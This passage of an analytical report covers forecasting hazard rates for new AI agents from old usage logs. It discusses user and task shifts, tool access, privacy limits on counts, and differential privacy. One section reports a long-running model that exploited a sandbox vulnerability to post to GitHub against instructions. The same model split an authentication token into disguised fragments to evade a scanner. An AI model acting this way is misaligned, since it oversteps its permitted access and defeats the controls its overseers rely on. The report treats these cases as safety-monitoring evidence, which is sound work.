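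Some of the apparent newcomers may be existing users doing different work. Johnston and colleagues classified people as developers or non-developers based on their Codex requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who used Codex for code in the autumn and for contracts in June would count as a non-developer for both periods.

The sharpest jump was inside OpenAI, where legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex in January 2026. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of their output tokens (the units of text that a model generates), and ChatGPT produced the rest. A month later, Codex's share was about 75%. The tools were improving, but OpenAI was also running training sessions to get its staff to use Codex. Codex logs from January to March would have contained few legal sessions, so any hazard specific to contracts or job applications would have looked negligible.

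Most companies will probably change more slowly than OpenAI. Its staff have unlimited use of the tools and know them unusually well, and Johnston and colleagues warn that the company isn't typical. At outside organisations, the average legal user generated only 1.9% of their tokens in Codex. But the share for OpenAI's legal team had been close to zero five months earlier, so a low share today is weak evidence of a low share in the summer.

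### Who gets access

The developer also decides who can use an agent. Opening Codex to free accounts let in people who would never have paid for it. By contrast, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a new long-running model only to a limited group of its staff, paused their access when problems appeared, and later restored it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to that model. Its logs therefore show how OpenAI's staff use a very persistent agent, and could be a poor guide to how a small business would use one.

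Restrictions on particular features have a similar effect. Suppose a developer limits advanced cyber features to vetted security teams. Suppose also that 1% of the predecessor's sessions were security work, and that the agent had a working attack against a live system in 10% of those. The situation frequency was then 0.1% of all sessions. If security work makes up 80% of the vetted teams' sessions and the 10% stays the same, their frequency is 8%, or 80 times higher. In the public version, the frequency should fall towards zero as long as the restriction holds.

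The predecessor's average of 0.1% is wrong for both groups, so the developer needs a separate forecast for each level of access, and a new one if it later opens the feature to everyone. By then it would have plenty of recent logs from the vetted teams, but they would not represent the public. Vetted teams probably work more often with permission and on test servers, while the public would include a few people looking for somebody to attack.

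The predecessor's restrictions also distort its logs. If it refused most cyber requests, people who wanted that help will have stopped asking or gone to another company. The logs then show less demand than there was, and some of those people may return when a successor accepts such requests.

Access to the strongest models also differs by product, partly because users choose different models. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June Economic Index that its Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. A new Opus model would therefore be used mostly for programming at first, even if office workers outnumbered programmers among Claude's users.

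### Following the same accounts across a release

A developer can separate the effect of new users from changes in existing users' habits by comparing what the same accounts did in the four weeks before a release and the four weeks after. The comparison uses only the accounts that were active in both periods, so new users can't have caused any change in what these accounts did.

If no accounts leave, the change in the overall average splits into two parts:

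change in average = (E₁ − E₀) + n × (N₁ − E₁)

E₀ and E₁ are the rates among existing accounts before and after the release, N₁ is the rate among new accounts, and n is the new accounts' share of sessions after the release. The bracket E₁ − E₀ is the change in existing users' habits, and the rest of the formula is the effect of new accounts.

Suppose that after a release, agents have access to a live database in 1.6% of existing accounts' sessions, up from 1%. If new accounts make up half of all sessions and their rate is 0.4%, the overall rate stays at 1%, because the change in percentage points is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1.6) = 0. If the new users later adopt the existing users' habits, the overall rate will rise to 1.6% without another release, and a developer that tracks only the overall rate will have no warning.

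Existing users also gain experience during those eight weeks, so some of the change in how they use the agent would have happened without the new model. A staggered release can separate the effect of experience from the effect of the model. Suppose the developer first gives the successor to a random half of its accounts, and live access rises from 1.0% to 1.6% in that half and from 1.0% to 1.2% in the other. About 0.2 percentage points of the rise would have happened anyway, so the successor caused the remaining 0.4. Letting customers choose when to switch would bias the comparison, because those who switch first probably also have the most ambitious projects.

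If every account has already switched, the developer can compare the change with how much the same accounts changed over an earlier eight weeks without a release. This test is weaker because the two periods may differ in other ways.

Detecting a change in how often a rare hazard occurs takes data from many accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts with 20 sessions each produce 40 hazardous situations before the release. An increase to 80 in the same number of sessions after the release would be hard to attribute to chance, but an increase to 50 could easily be chance. A developer will usually learn more by tracking a common precondition for the hazard, such as permission to write to a live system.

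An account may cover more than one person. A company may add 50 employees, or connect a second agent, under an account that looks unchanged. Comparing the same accounts before and after a release also works only where the developer can recognise the same user over time. Anthropic can do that in Claude Code, but it says it can't directly measure how long users have been active on its API. Neither its agent study nor the Codex study reports such a comparison, so their trends mix the arrival of new users with changes in existing users' habits.

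### Harder tasks, or just more of them?

People have been giving Codex longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate, from prompts in a small sample of individual accounts, how long an experienced person would need for each task without AI. The share of active users who sent at least one prompt for a task estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

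Those figures count people who sent *at least one* such prompt, so they would rise with the number of prompts even if the mix of tasks stayed the same. If all users were alike, 2.8 times as many prompts would explain the increase for one-hour tasks, but the increase for eight-hour tasks would require 14 times as many. Many people did use Codex more heavily, but a 14-fold increase for a typical user seems unlikely, so the tasks probably got longer.

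Either explanation is a problem for someone forecasting from old logs, because more prompts per person mean more sessions and longer tasks mean more steps in each session. The longest tasks also tend to come at the start of a thread. The first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be worth over an hour of human work. A developer with limited time to watch for changes in tasks could start with opening requests.

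The Economic Index comes closer to comparing tasks before and after a particular release. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled use of Claude in November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) took another sample from 5 to 12 February 2026, three months after that release and just as Opus 4.6 came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that usage spread out but got simpler between the two samples. If better models mainly attracted harder work, you would expect usage to get more complex.

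One reason may be that some of the harder work had moved. NeuronFeed, summarising the same data, reports that coding was still 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, but that coding tasks were increasingly moving to automated workflows on the API. Someone counting coding hazards on Claude.ai alone would have seen them become rarer, although the same jobs would have been running on the API, probably with less supervision.

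Two samples taken a few months apart can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. In the June report, Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They dropped sharply on 16 April, so a model released that morning would have seemed to cause the drop.

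Over longer periods, usage changes for several overlapping reasons. In an earlier report on eight months of Claude.ai use, Anthropic notes that tasks changed alongside better models, new product features and a broader range of users. A forecaster could fit a trend to those months but couldn't say how much of it would continue with the next model.

### New products

New products, such as Cowork, change tasks more abruptly than new models seem to. The Decoder reports Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, from more than 600,000 organisations. The largest category, at 33.4%, was business process and operations, which includes reconciling spreadsheets and combining status updates into one report. Content creation and copywriting came next, at 16.4%. Claude Code's logs are overwhelmingly about software, so they would have been little use for predicting how often an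 office agent might overwrite the only copy of a company's accounts.

The May figures describe Cowork after its launch, so they don't show who did this work before or with which tool. Some of it may have moved from ordinary chat, where the model could explain how to reconcile a spreadsheet but the user had to do it. If so, the agent adds a new hazard to an existing task because it can change the file.

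*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. According to the summary in *AI Agent Adoption Study*, productivity and learning accounted for 57% of requests to the agent, and 28% of its adopters worked in digital technology. Over time, users moved from media and travel towards more cognitively demanding topics. Because of this drift, logs from a browser agent's first weeks would overrepresent film recommendations and hotel searches and underrepresent the work that people trust it with later.

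Perplexity has since launched a more autonomous product, Computer. Johnston and colleagues summarise a 2026 study that compared it with Perplexity's search product on matched tasks. Computer did substantially more of the work for the user and widened the range of tasks people attempted. So even a forecaster who matched every old task to its new equivalent would miss tasks that people hadn't tried before.

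Anthropic's June report offers the best evidence that the product matters more than the model. It rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people were making, and the rest came from people delegating more in Claude Code when making the same kind of thing. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

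Claude Code's stronger models don't fully account for the gap. Among conversations served by Sonnet, a less capable model line than Opus, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product likely matters more than the underlying model. However, people who like to delegate may choose Claude Code, so moving a cautious office worker to it might not change their habits much.

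### How people adapt their prompts

Existing users can also change what they write when the model improves, even if their task stays the same. A 2024 experiment by Jahani and colleagues separated the effect of this change from the effect of the better model. The researchers randomly assigned people to the image generator DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3 and gave them ten attempts each to write a prompt that would reproduce a target picture. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. The researchers then ran prompts written for one model through the other and found that about half of the improvement came from the better model and about half from people writing different prompts for it.

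Replaying only the old prompts with the new model would have shown about half of the improvement. Deployment simulation also misses how users adapt to a new model, because the logged messages come from people who had adapted to its predecessor. Users adapting to a new agent might ask for a finished migration instead of a script to review. The one-half figure is specific to the picture-matching task, so a forecaster can't apply it to coding sessions. The result does show, however, that people with the same goal can adapt within ten attempts.

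### What agents can reach

The environment affects harm most directly, because an agent can only delete a database it can reach. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied the spread of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or controlling a browser. Stein collected 177,436 public tools and used a language model to sort them into tools that only read data, tools that help the agent reason, and tools that act on something outside the agent.

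| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that act, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Tools that act, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

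The share of tools that act rose fairly steadily, and Stein fits it with a smooth curve that gradually levels off. Total downloads grew much faster, from 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. In the formula for the expected count, growth in use raises N and the shift towards tools that act changes the shares pₖ, so a developer using year-old logs would get both wrong.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, make forecasting especially difficult. A tool that can only transfer cryptocurrency has obvious hazards, while a browser can reach a bank, a medical record or a social media account, depending on where the user is logged in. The increase in the share of general-purpose tools is less certain than the increase in the share of tools that act, because human experts agreed with the model's general-purpose label only 72% of the time,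 compared with 81% for the label that separates acting from reading and reasoning.

Downloads are also a poor proxy for sessions. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A developer who installs a browser tool and tries it once counts as much as one whose agent uses it all day. Ready-made connectors in products like Claude.ai don't appear in the download figures. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

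A developer could still use lists of public tools to find environments that its logs don't yet contain. For example, an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own products in April and August 2025. As Stein points out, this method will stop working if agents start writing their own tools as needed, and the rapid growth in servers built with AI assistance suggests that they could.

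Permissions are part of the environment too, and they depend on the product's design. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which requires approval for sensitive operations, with Comet, which runs on its own once the user starts it. The same request to cancel a subscription can therefore involve a human check in one product but not in the other. Yang's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* distinguishes how long a product can run with minimal human intervention from how much of the user's digital world it can read and change. A developer can increase either without the other, so a forecaster should record them separately.

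### A sandbox that stopped holding

A better model can also change its environment without anyone granting it more access. OpenAI says that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of their *sandbox*, an isolated area meant to keep an agent away from other systems, but that its new long-running model often kept trying. In one test, the new model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, then submitted its results to the public GitHub repository.

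In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

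This is the clearest case of an abrupt change that came from the model. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI found them only because it was monitoring a small group of users. The agent created these situations itself, so the earlier model's logs would have shown only agents giving up at the edge of the sandbox.

The users and tasks probably changed too, since people who have a model that can work for days will give it problems that take days. OpenAI doesn't report how often the new failures occurred or how the staff's requests differed from earlier ones, so its account can't show how much of the change came from each. It does show that a developer can't treat a sandbox as a fixed part of the environment when a new agent is more persistent than the one the sandbox was built for.

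Of the three factors, environments have the weakest evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic can count accounts and classify requests, though they haven't separated the effect of a release from other causes. For environments, the best public trend is a record of tool downloads. No developer seems to have published the share of sessions in which its agent could write to a live system, or how that share changed when a new model came out. Developers could start to fill this gap by recording which systems and permissions each session starts with and which ones the agent gains during it.

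## How do privacy limits bias the counts?

Recording each session's permissions only helps with sessions the developer is allowed to examine. Consent settings and contracts exclude much of the traffic, and the rest usually passes through privacy protections before an analyst sees any numbers. Both steps can remove hazardous sessions from the counts. These losses mostly make hazards look rarer than they are, because the sessions that customers guard most closely tend to be the ones where an agent could do the most damage.

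In an invented example of how the losses add up, the predecessor had 750,000 sessions, of which 330 were hazardous (4.4 per 10,000).

### Covered traffic

*Covered traffic* is the part of all traffic that consent, contracts and technical limits allow the developer to analyse. Suppose it makes up 40% of the sessions in the example, or 300,000, and contains 60 of the hazardous ones. The developer then measures 2 per 10,000. The 450,000 sessions it can't analyse contain the other 270, or 6 per 10,000, so

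true frequency = 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 per 10,000

which is more than twice the observed figure. Analysing more of the covered traffic would only give a more precise 2. Researchers who need patients' consent to use their medical records have the same difficulty. If the patients who refuse are sicker than those who agree, a study will underestimate how common an illness is, however many records it includes.

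OpenAI's chat study shows how much traffic a developer may have to leave out. Williams and colleagues excluded business, API and Codex traffic, Temporary Chats (conversations that users don't want to keep), conversations with file attachments (which their software couldn't yet process), and all conversations from OpenAI's own staff and from users who don't let OpenAI use their data. They note that their estimates are most representative of the remaining traffic.

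Most of these exclusions would matter more for agents than for chat. An agent can delete a production database only for a user who has one, usually a business, whereas a chatbot can give a hateful answer to anyone. PocketOS, for example, was a business, and traffic from a coding tool like Cursor presumably reaches Anthropic through the API. Attached files are often material for the agent to work on, such as confidential accounts that it could send to the wrong person. People probably choose Temporary Chats for matters they consider sensitive.

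Some exclusions could instead cause an overcount. People who never look at the privacy settings may also be more likely to paste a live password into a chat, while large companies may give their agents very narrow permissions. Leaving out staff probably removes many deliberate attempts to break the model. But for any hazard that requires access to a production system, an undercount seems much more likely.

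OpenAI's replay of coding sessions used only sessions from its own staff, nearly the opposite of the chat study's coverage. So neither study included agents working inside other companies.

Anthropic's recent work with outside researchers has the same gap. *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which three outside institutions designed and ran studies of Claude usage with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. One was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to an appendix, METR's study drew on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from before and after a model release so that METR could compare usage. That is close to the comparison a forecaster needs, but the sessions came only from people on consumer plans who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The pilot included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it couldn't detect a change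 in how companies use the agent.

### How long the logs last

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in September 2025. According to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, which relays a TechCrunch report, users had until 28 September to decide whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions. For those who didn't opt out, it extended retention to five years. Previously, it deleted consumers' conversations within 30 days unless the law or its policies required otherwise, though it could keep those flagged as violations for up to two years. Another revision in June 2026 again applied only to consumer accounts, and *Claude Datenschutz* notes that business customers usually have their own data agreements.

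Keeping flagged sessions longer than ordinary ones distorts any count taken from the archive. Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 sessions a month and the developer flags 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. If the developer keeps ordinary sessions for one month and flagged ones for two years, after a year the archive holds 999,000 ordinary sessions and 12,000 flagged ones. The flagged share is then about 1.2%, roughly twelve times too high. Flagged sessions presumably contain more hazards than ordinary ones, so this is one of the few privacy rules that would cause an overcount. The developer can avoid this by counting each month's sessions before deleting any of them.

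Short retention also prevents developers from recounting old traffic. If a developer recognises a new kind of hazard in October and keeps its logs for 30 days, it can look back only to September. It still has its totals from earlier months, but they don't include that hazard.

Data retention terms for business customers have been changing quickly. Many regulated firms wanted *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Anthropic dropped this option for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, and now keeps their prompts and responses for 30 days. It reasons that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction alone would miss it.

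Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes the compromise that followed. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped design the system, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. If an agent obtained credentials it shouldn't have at one of those banks, the bank might know about it while the developer's count omitted the session.

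Retention terms also affect which sessions take place at all. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia limits Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and uses its own models for proprietary projects. Booz Allen has barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work that involves proprietary software. These sessions never happened on Anthropic's models, so a count of the predecessor's hazards could be exactly right without them. The forecast could still be far too low if the successor comes with terms that these firms accept.

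### Groups that are too small to report

The 60 hazardous sessions in covered traffic still have to get through the privacy protections. Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio four layers of these:

1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster leaves out private information again.
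4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes every cluster that still contains private information.

In a test of the privacy layers on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. This fell to about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A model did the scoring, but it had correctly scored about 98% of the examples in a separate test set.

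The second layer applies an *aggregation minimum*, the smallest number of users or records a group must contain before analysts may see it. Anthropic applied such minimums to tool calls and customers in its agent study, and warns in a footnote that tasks only a few customers perform will not appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

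Here is how a minimum of ten customers per group could affect the example:

| Type of work | Customers | Sessions | Hazardous sessions | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing web applications | 4,000 | 220,000 | 18 | Yes |
| Changing databases | 600 | 77,000 | 12 | Yes |
| Moving patient records | 6 | 1,200 | 14 | No |
| Updating factory software | 3 | 800 | 9 | No |
| Correcting payrolls | 4 | 1,000 | 7 | No |

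The report leaves out only 1% of the sessions but half of the hazards, so it counts 30 hazardous sessions instead of 60. The half is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have published how real hazards divide between large and small groups. Unusual work is plausibly more hazardous, though, because a developer is less likely to have built safeguards for a job that only three customers do.

The minimum can also produce misleading changes between reports. If four more customers start using the agent to move patient records, that group reaches ten customers and enters the report. The reported number of hazardous sessions rises from 30 to at least 44, although the agent meets hazards no more often in any type of work. Someone comparing the two reports could easily mistake the increase for the effect of a new model.

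The number of sessions below the minimum also depends on how finely the developer divides them. A single group called "working with company records" would have had enough customers to appear, but the analyst would have learned much less from it about what the agent was doing. Outsiders can't estimate the loss in Clio because Anthropic doesn't disclose the number of clusters, which it says people could use to work out how much coordinated abuse they could get away with.

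Anthropic's second version of Clio, used for safety work, has no minimums and can link results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. In October 2024, Anthropic released its first model that could operate a computer desktop, and it used the safety version to look for unpredicted harms in a sample of sessions where Claude was operating one. The safety version also covers some API traffic, but not that of customers with zero-retention agreements. A developer with a similar system could use it to count hazards without losing any to the minimums, and release only the totals.

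### Summaries, unlinked calls and unread records

Even when a session is kept after aggregation, its summary can omit the detail that made it hazardous. Clio's instructions limit each summary to two sentences and prohibit proper nouns. A summary of the PocketOS session could accurately mention the credential mismatch and leave out both the root token and the live database. When reviewers checked 200 of Clio's summaries, they judged 96% accurate, and most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics. But they were checking whether each summary matched its conversation, and a good summary of what the user wanted can leave out everything the agent found while doing the task.

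If the developer counts hazards from the summaries, and 40% of the summaries omit the live system or the credential, the count falls from 30 hazardous sessions to 18. That is a rate of 0.6 per 10,000 covered sessions, about a seventh of the true rate of 4.4.

Unlinked API calls can lead an analyst to count one hazard several times, but they can also hide a hazard, for example if one part of a customer's system finds a token and another part, in a separate request, gets stuck on the task. The size of the overcount depends on how many calls each hazardous situation lasts. If that number is always the same,

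situations per session = share of calls made in a hazardous situation × calls per session / calls per situation

Suppose 0.1% of calls take place in a hazardous situation and sessions average 50 calls. If each situation lasts ten calls, one occurs for every 200 sessions. If each lasts two calls, one occurs for every 40. A random sample of separate calls would look the same in both cases. Such a sample would also make a faster agent appear safer, since an agent that gets out of trouble in half as many calls will have half as many calls from hazardous situations in the sample, even if it gets into trouble just as often.

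Customers could restore the links by attaching a random session number to each request. The number would reveal nothing about the user, but 50 linked steps reveal far more about a customer's business than one step does, so the linked records would need stronger protection. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on how to link requests without giving up privacy.

Privacy rules also prevent reviewers from checking the classifier's labels on customers' sessions. Anthropic couldn't inspect the tool calls in its agent study by hand, so it validated Claude's labels on internal data where possible. The developer must then assume that the classifier makes the same errors on customers' sessions as on internal ones. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of hazards in the staff's coding sessions but only 50% in a hospital's sessions. If it finds 24 real hazards at the hospital, a developer using the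 80% rate would estimate a total of 30, but the true total would be 48.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are hard to apply to its detailed descriptions. *Differential privacy* provides such a guarantee by adding randomness to the results. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set of possible results E,

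Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with your record in the data as without it. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether your record was included. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Before publishing a count, a developer can add random noise from a *Laplace distribution*, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity / ε, where sensitivity is the most that one record can change the count (unrelated to a classifier's sensitivity). At ε = 1 and a sensitivity of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4. That is trivial for a count of 3,000 but nearly half of a count of 3, which would be published as zero or less about one time in 40.

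A count of 3 is very uncertain even without privacy noise, because chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 1.7 if hazards arise independently. At this setting, chance variation exceeds the privacy noise for every count above 2, so the hazard's rarity usually affects a forecast more than the noise does. Developers often do two other things along with adding noise, and these cause larger problems.

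One privacy limit restricts how much each person can contribute to the count. The guarantee above protects a single record, such as one session, so a person with 300 sessions gets much weaker protection. To protect the whole person, the developer has to cap the number of sessions counted per person and then add enough noise to hide that many. Suppose 40 people had one hazardous session each and two heavy users had 30 each, for a total of 100.

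| Cap per person | Average published count | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 7 |
| 15 | 70 | 21 |
| 30 | 100 | 42 |

A low cap leaves out most of the heavy users' hazardous sessions, while a high cap adds so much noise that the count is unreliable. Of these four caps, 15 has the smallest typical error (about 37, combining bias and noise), which is still more than a third of the true count. The problem is probably worse for agents than for chat, since one customer's automated workflow can start thousands of sessions. If the developer instead counts *people* who had at least one hazardous session, the count is 42 with a standard deviation of only 1.4. But to convert that into a frequency of hazardous sessions, the developer would need to know how those sessions are spread across people.

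The other is replacing negative counts with zero, which a developer might do because an agent can't meet minus two hazards. If the true count is zero, the noise is negative half the time, and setting those negative values to zero raises the average count to 0.5. A report would then show about 500 hazards across 1,000 groups that had none. If the developer keeps the negative counts, the errors mostly cancel, and the total for those groups has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 45. A single noisy count of the grand total would be more accurate still.

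### Differentially private alternatives to Clio

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system, built at Google, for summarising conversations. The system adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it measures cluster sizes, and it skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's summary using only the most frequent keywords. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model leaving out names.

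Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. As they tightened the privacy settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Topic coverage, a measure of how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries, fell from 0.723 to 0.078. Even the first tightening reduced the number of clusters by 11% and topic coverage by 36%. They suspect that the private clustering may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, but they can't tell from their tests which ones. Someone counting hazards would have to assume that rare and unusual work is left out first.

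The privacy protection gained in return is not especially strong. Adding up the values of ε for the clustering, keywords and cluster sizes gives 4 at the strictest setting, which means a result can be up to about 55 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. At the loosest setting, ε is 16 and the factor is almost nine million. These are worst-case limits, and the real leakage is probably far smaller. The protection applies to single conversations, and the researchers leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

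Language models that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, apparently because Urania's were more concise. This preference is not evidence about the conversations that were left out of the clusters.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses Urania to study what people ask Google's models to do with images. Losing unusual requests does little harm when studying broad trends like these. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict differential privacy, including Urania, and notes that most earlier work publishes a separate noisy count for each attribute. Separate counts are a problem for estimating hazards, which usually depend on a combination of attributes. For example, if 1% of sessions have live access and 5% have a blocked task, the share with both could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

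A developer that already knows which hazards it wants to count doesn't need private clustering. It can define 20 kinds of hazardous situation in advance, assign each session to at most one, and publish 20 noisy counts. At ε = 1 per session, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a count of 200 would be accurate to within about 2%. The definitions could include every combination that matters. The developer would still need something like Clio to find new kinds of hazard.

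### Protecting privacy while counting more hazards

There are good reasons to accept some loss of accuracy. People tell these systems about their illnesses and their employers' secrets. Tamkin and colleagues add that human reviewers may find the material distressing and that usage data can reveal a company's user base to its competitors. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that layers of informal protection, such as Clio's, aren't enough without a formal guarantee.

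Stronger privacy protection can make a count more accurate if it persuades more customers to take part. In the example, suppose that customers with 300,000 of the 450,000 uncovered sessions agree to join once they trust the system, and that 180 of those sessions are hazardous. Covered traffic now has 240 hazardous sessions in 600,000, or 4 per 10,000. If the new protections hide a tenth of the hazardous sessions, the developer measures 3.6 per 10,000. That is much closer to the true rate of 4.4 than the original 2, which would be lower still after the original system's other losses.

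The most useful remedy is to classify sessions before aggregating them. A model reads the whole session in a secure environment and answers a narrow question, such as "Did the agent hold a credential that could change a live system while its task was blocked?" Only the yes or no leaves that environment, so the count doesn't depend on a summary that might omit the answer. Clio can already do much of this. Its model rates how concerning a conversation is by returning only a number from 1 to 5, and on 200 conversations those scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores. Clio can also use a yes-or-no question to select conversations, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections.

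The developer can then add up the answers before applying any minimum. The three small groups in the table have 13 customers in total (assuming no customer is in two groups), which is enough for a combined row for "all other work", with 3,000 sessions, 30 of them hazardous. Readers don't learn that anyone was moving patient records, but the total is right. The combined row needs at least two groups, because readers could work out a single hidden group's numbers by subtraction.

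Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes a similar approach in Anthropic's Smart Reports, which lets a company's administrators see how a team uses Claude. Sessions that touch on subjects like health, religion or union activity count towards the overall statistics, but Claude writes no summary of them. A hazard count could treat sensitive sessions in the same way. But Smart Reports isn't available to companies that manage their own encryption keys or have a set-up for US health-data rules, so some of the most sensitive work would still be missing.

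Those companies would have to do the counting themselves. A bank that keeps its own logs could run the developer's classifier on them and send back two monthly totals, the number of sessions checked and the number of hazards found. Its staff are allowed to read the raw records, so they could also check a sample of the classifier's answers, which the developer can't do.

Even a small count of this kind would help. If a few business customers checked 20,000 sessions and found 12 hazards, the frequency in uncovered traffic would be 6 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 10. Combining this with the 2 per 10,000 in covered traffic gives an overall frequency between about 2.7 and 7.1 per 10,000. The customers who volunteer may well be the most careful, in which case the true figure is higher.

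## How can old counts be adjusted for a new agent?

A count from the earlier model's traffic describes only that model, even if it allows for traffic that wasn't covered. To forecast how often the new agent will meet hazardous situations, the developer has to adjust the count for whatever it expects to differ, then check those expectations against early use.

Suppose the predecessor served 1,000,000 sessions of three kinds, and the developer knows how many hazardous situations arose in each:

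| Type of work | Share of predecessor's sessions | Hazardous situations | Per 10,000 sessions | Forecast share for successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive coding | 80% | 80 | 1 | 60% |
| Unattended coding | 15% | 120 | 8 | 25% |
| Office work on live accounts | 5% | 100 | 20 | 15% |

The predecessor's overall frequency is 300 in a million, or 3.0 per 10,000 sessions.

### Reweighting by group

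The simplest adjustment keeps the frequency in each group and replaces the old shares with the forecast ones:

0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.6 per 10,000

The frequency nearly doubles even though no type of work has become more hazardous. Office work accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 increase, so the forecast depends mostly on whether its share triples.

The successor may also get further through tasks on its own. If it reaches hazardous states 1.5 times as often in unattended coding, the frequency there rises from 8 to 12, and the forecast becomes 0.6 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.6. A developer could estimate the 1.5 by running both models on the same unattended tasks and dividing the successor's rate of hazardous states by the earlier model's.

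Statisticians call this kind of reweighting *poststratification*. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of the web contains AI-generated text, because its sample doesn't contain groups of pages in their true proportions. It estimates the share of pages with AI-generated text in each group, then weights the groups by their number of pages in one estimate and by PageRank, a measure of how likely a random surfer is to land on a site, in another. An agent's developer could similarly weight by sessions to plan its reviews and by customers to learn what the average customer faces.

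The same calculation can be done session by session. Each old session gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.75 for interactive coding, 1.67 for unattended coding and 3 for office work. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for agents, weights its sample the same way. Add-ons with scripts made up 11.5% of the 31,132 add-ons but, by design, 40% of the sample. Each add-on with scripts therefore counts as 0.115 / 0.40 = 0.29 of an add-on in the totals, and each add-on without them counts as 0.885 / 0.60 = 1.48.

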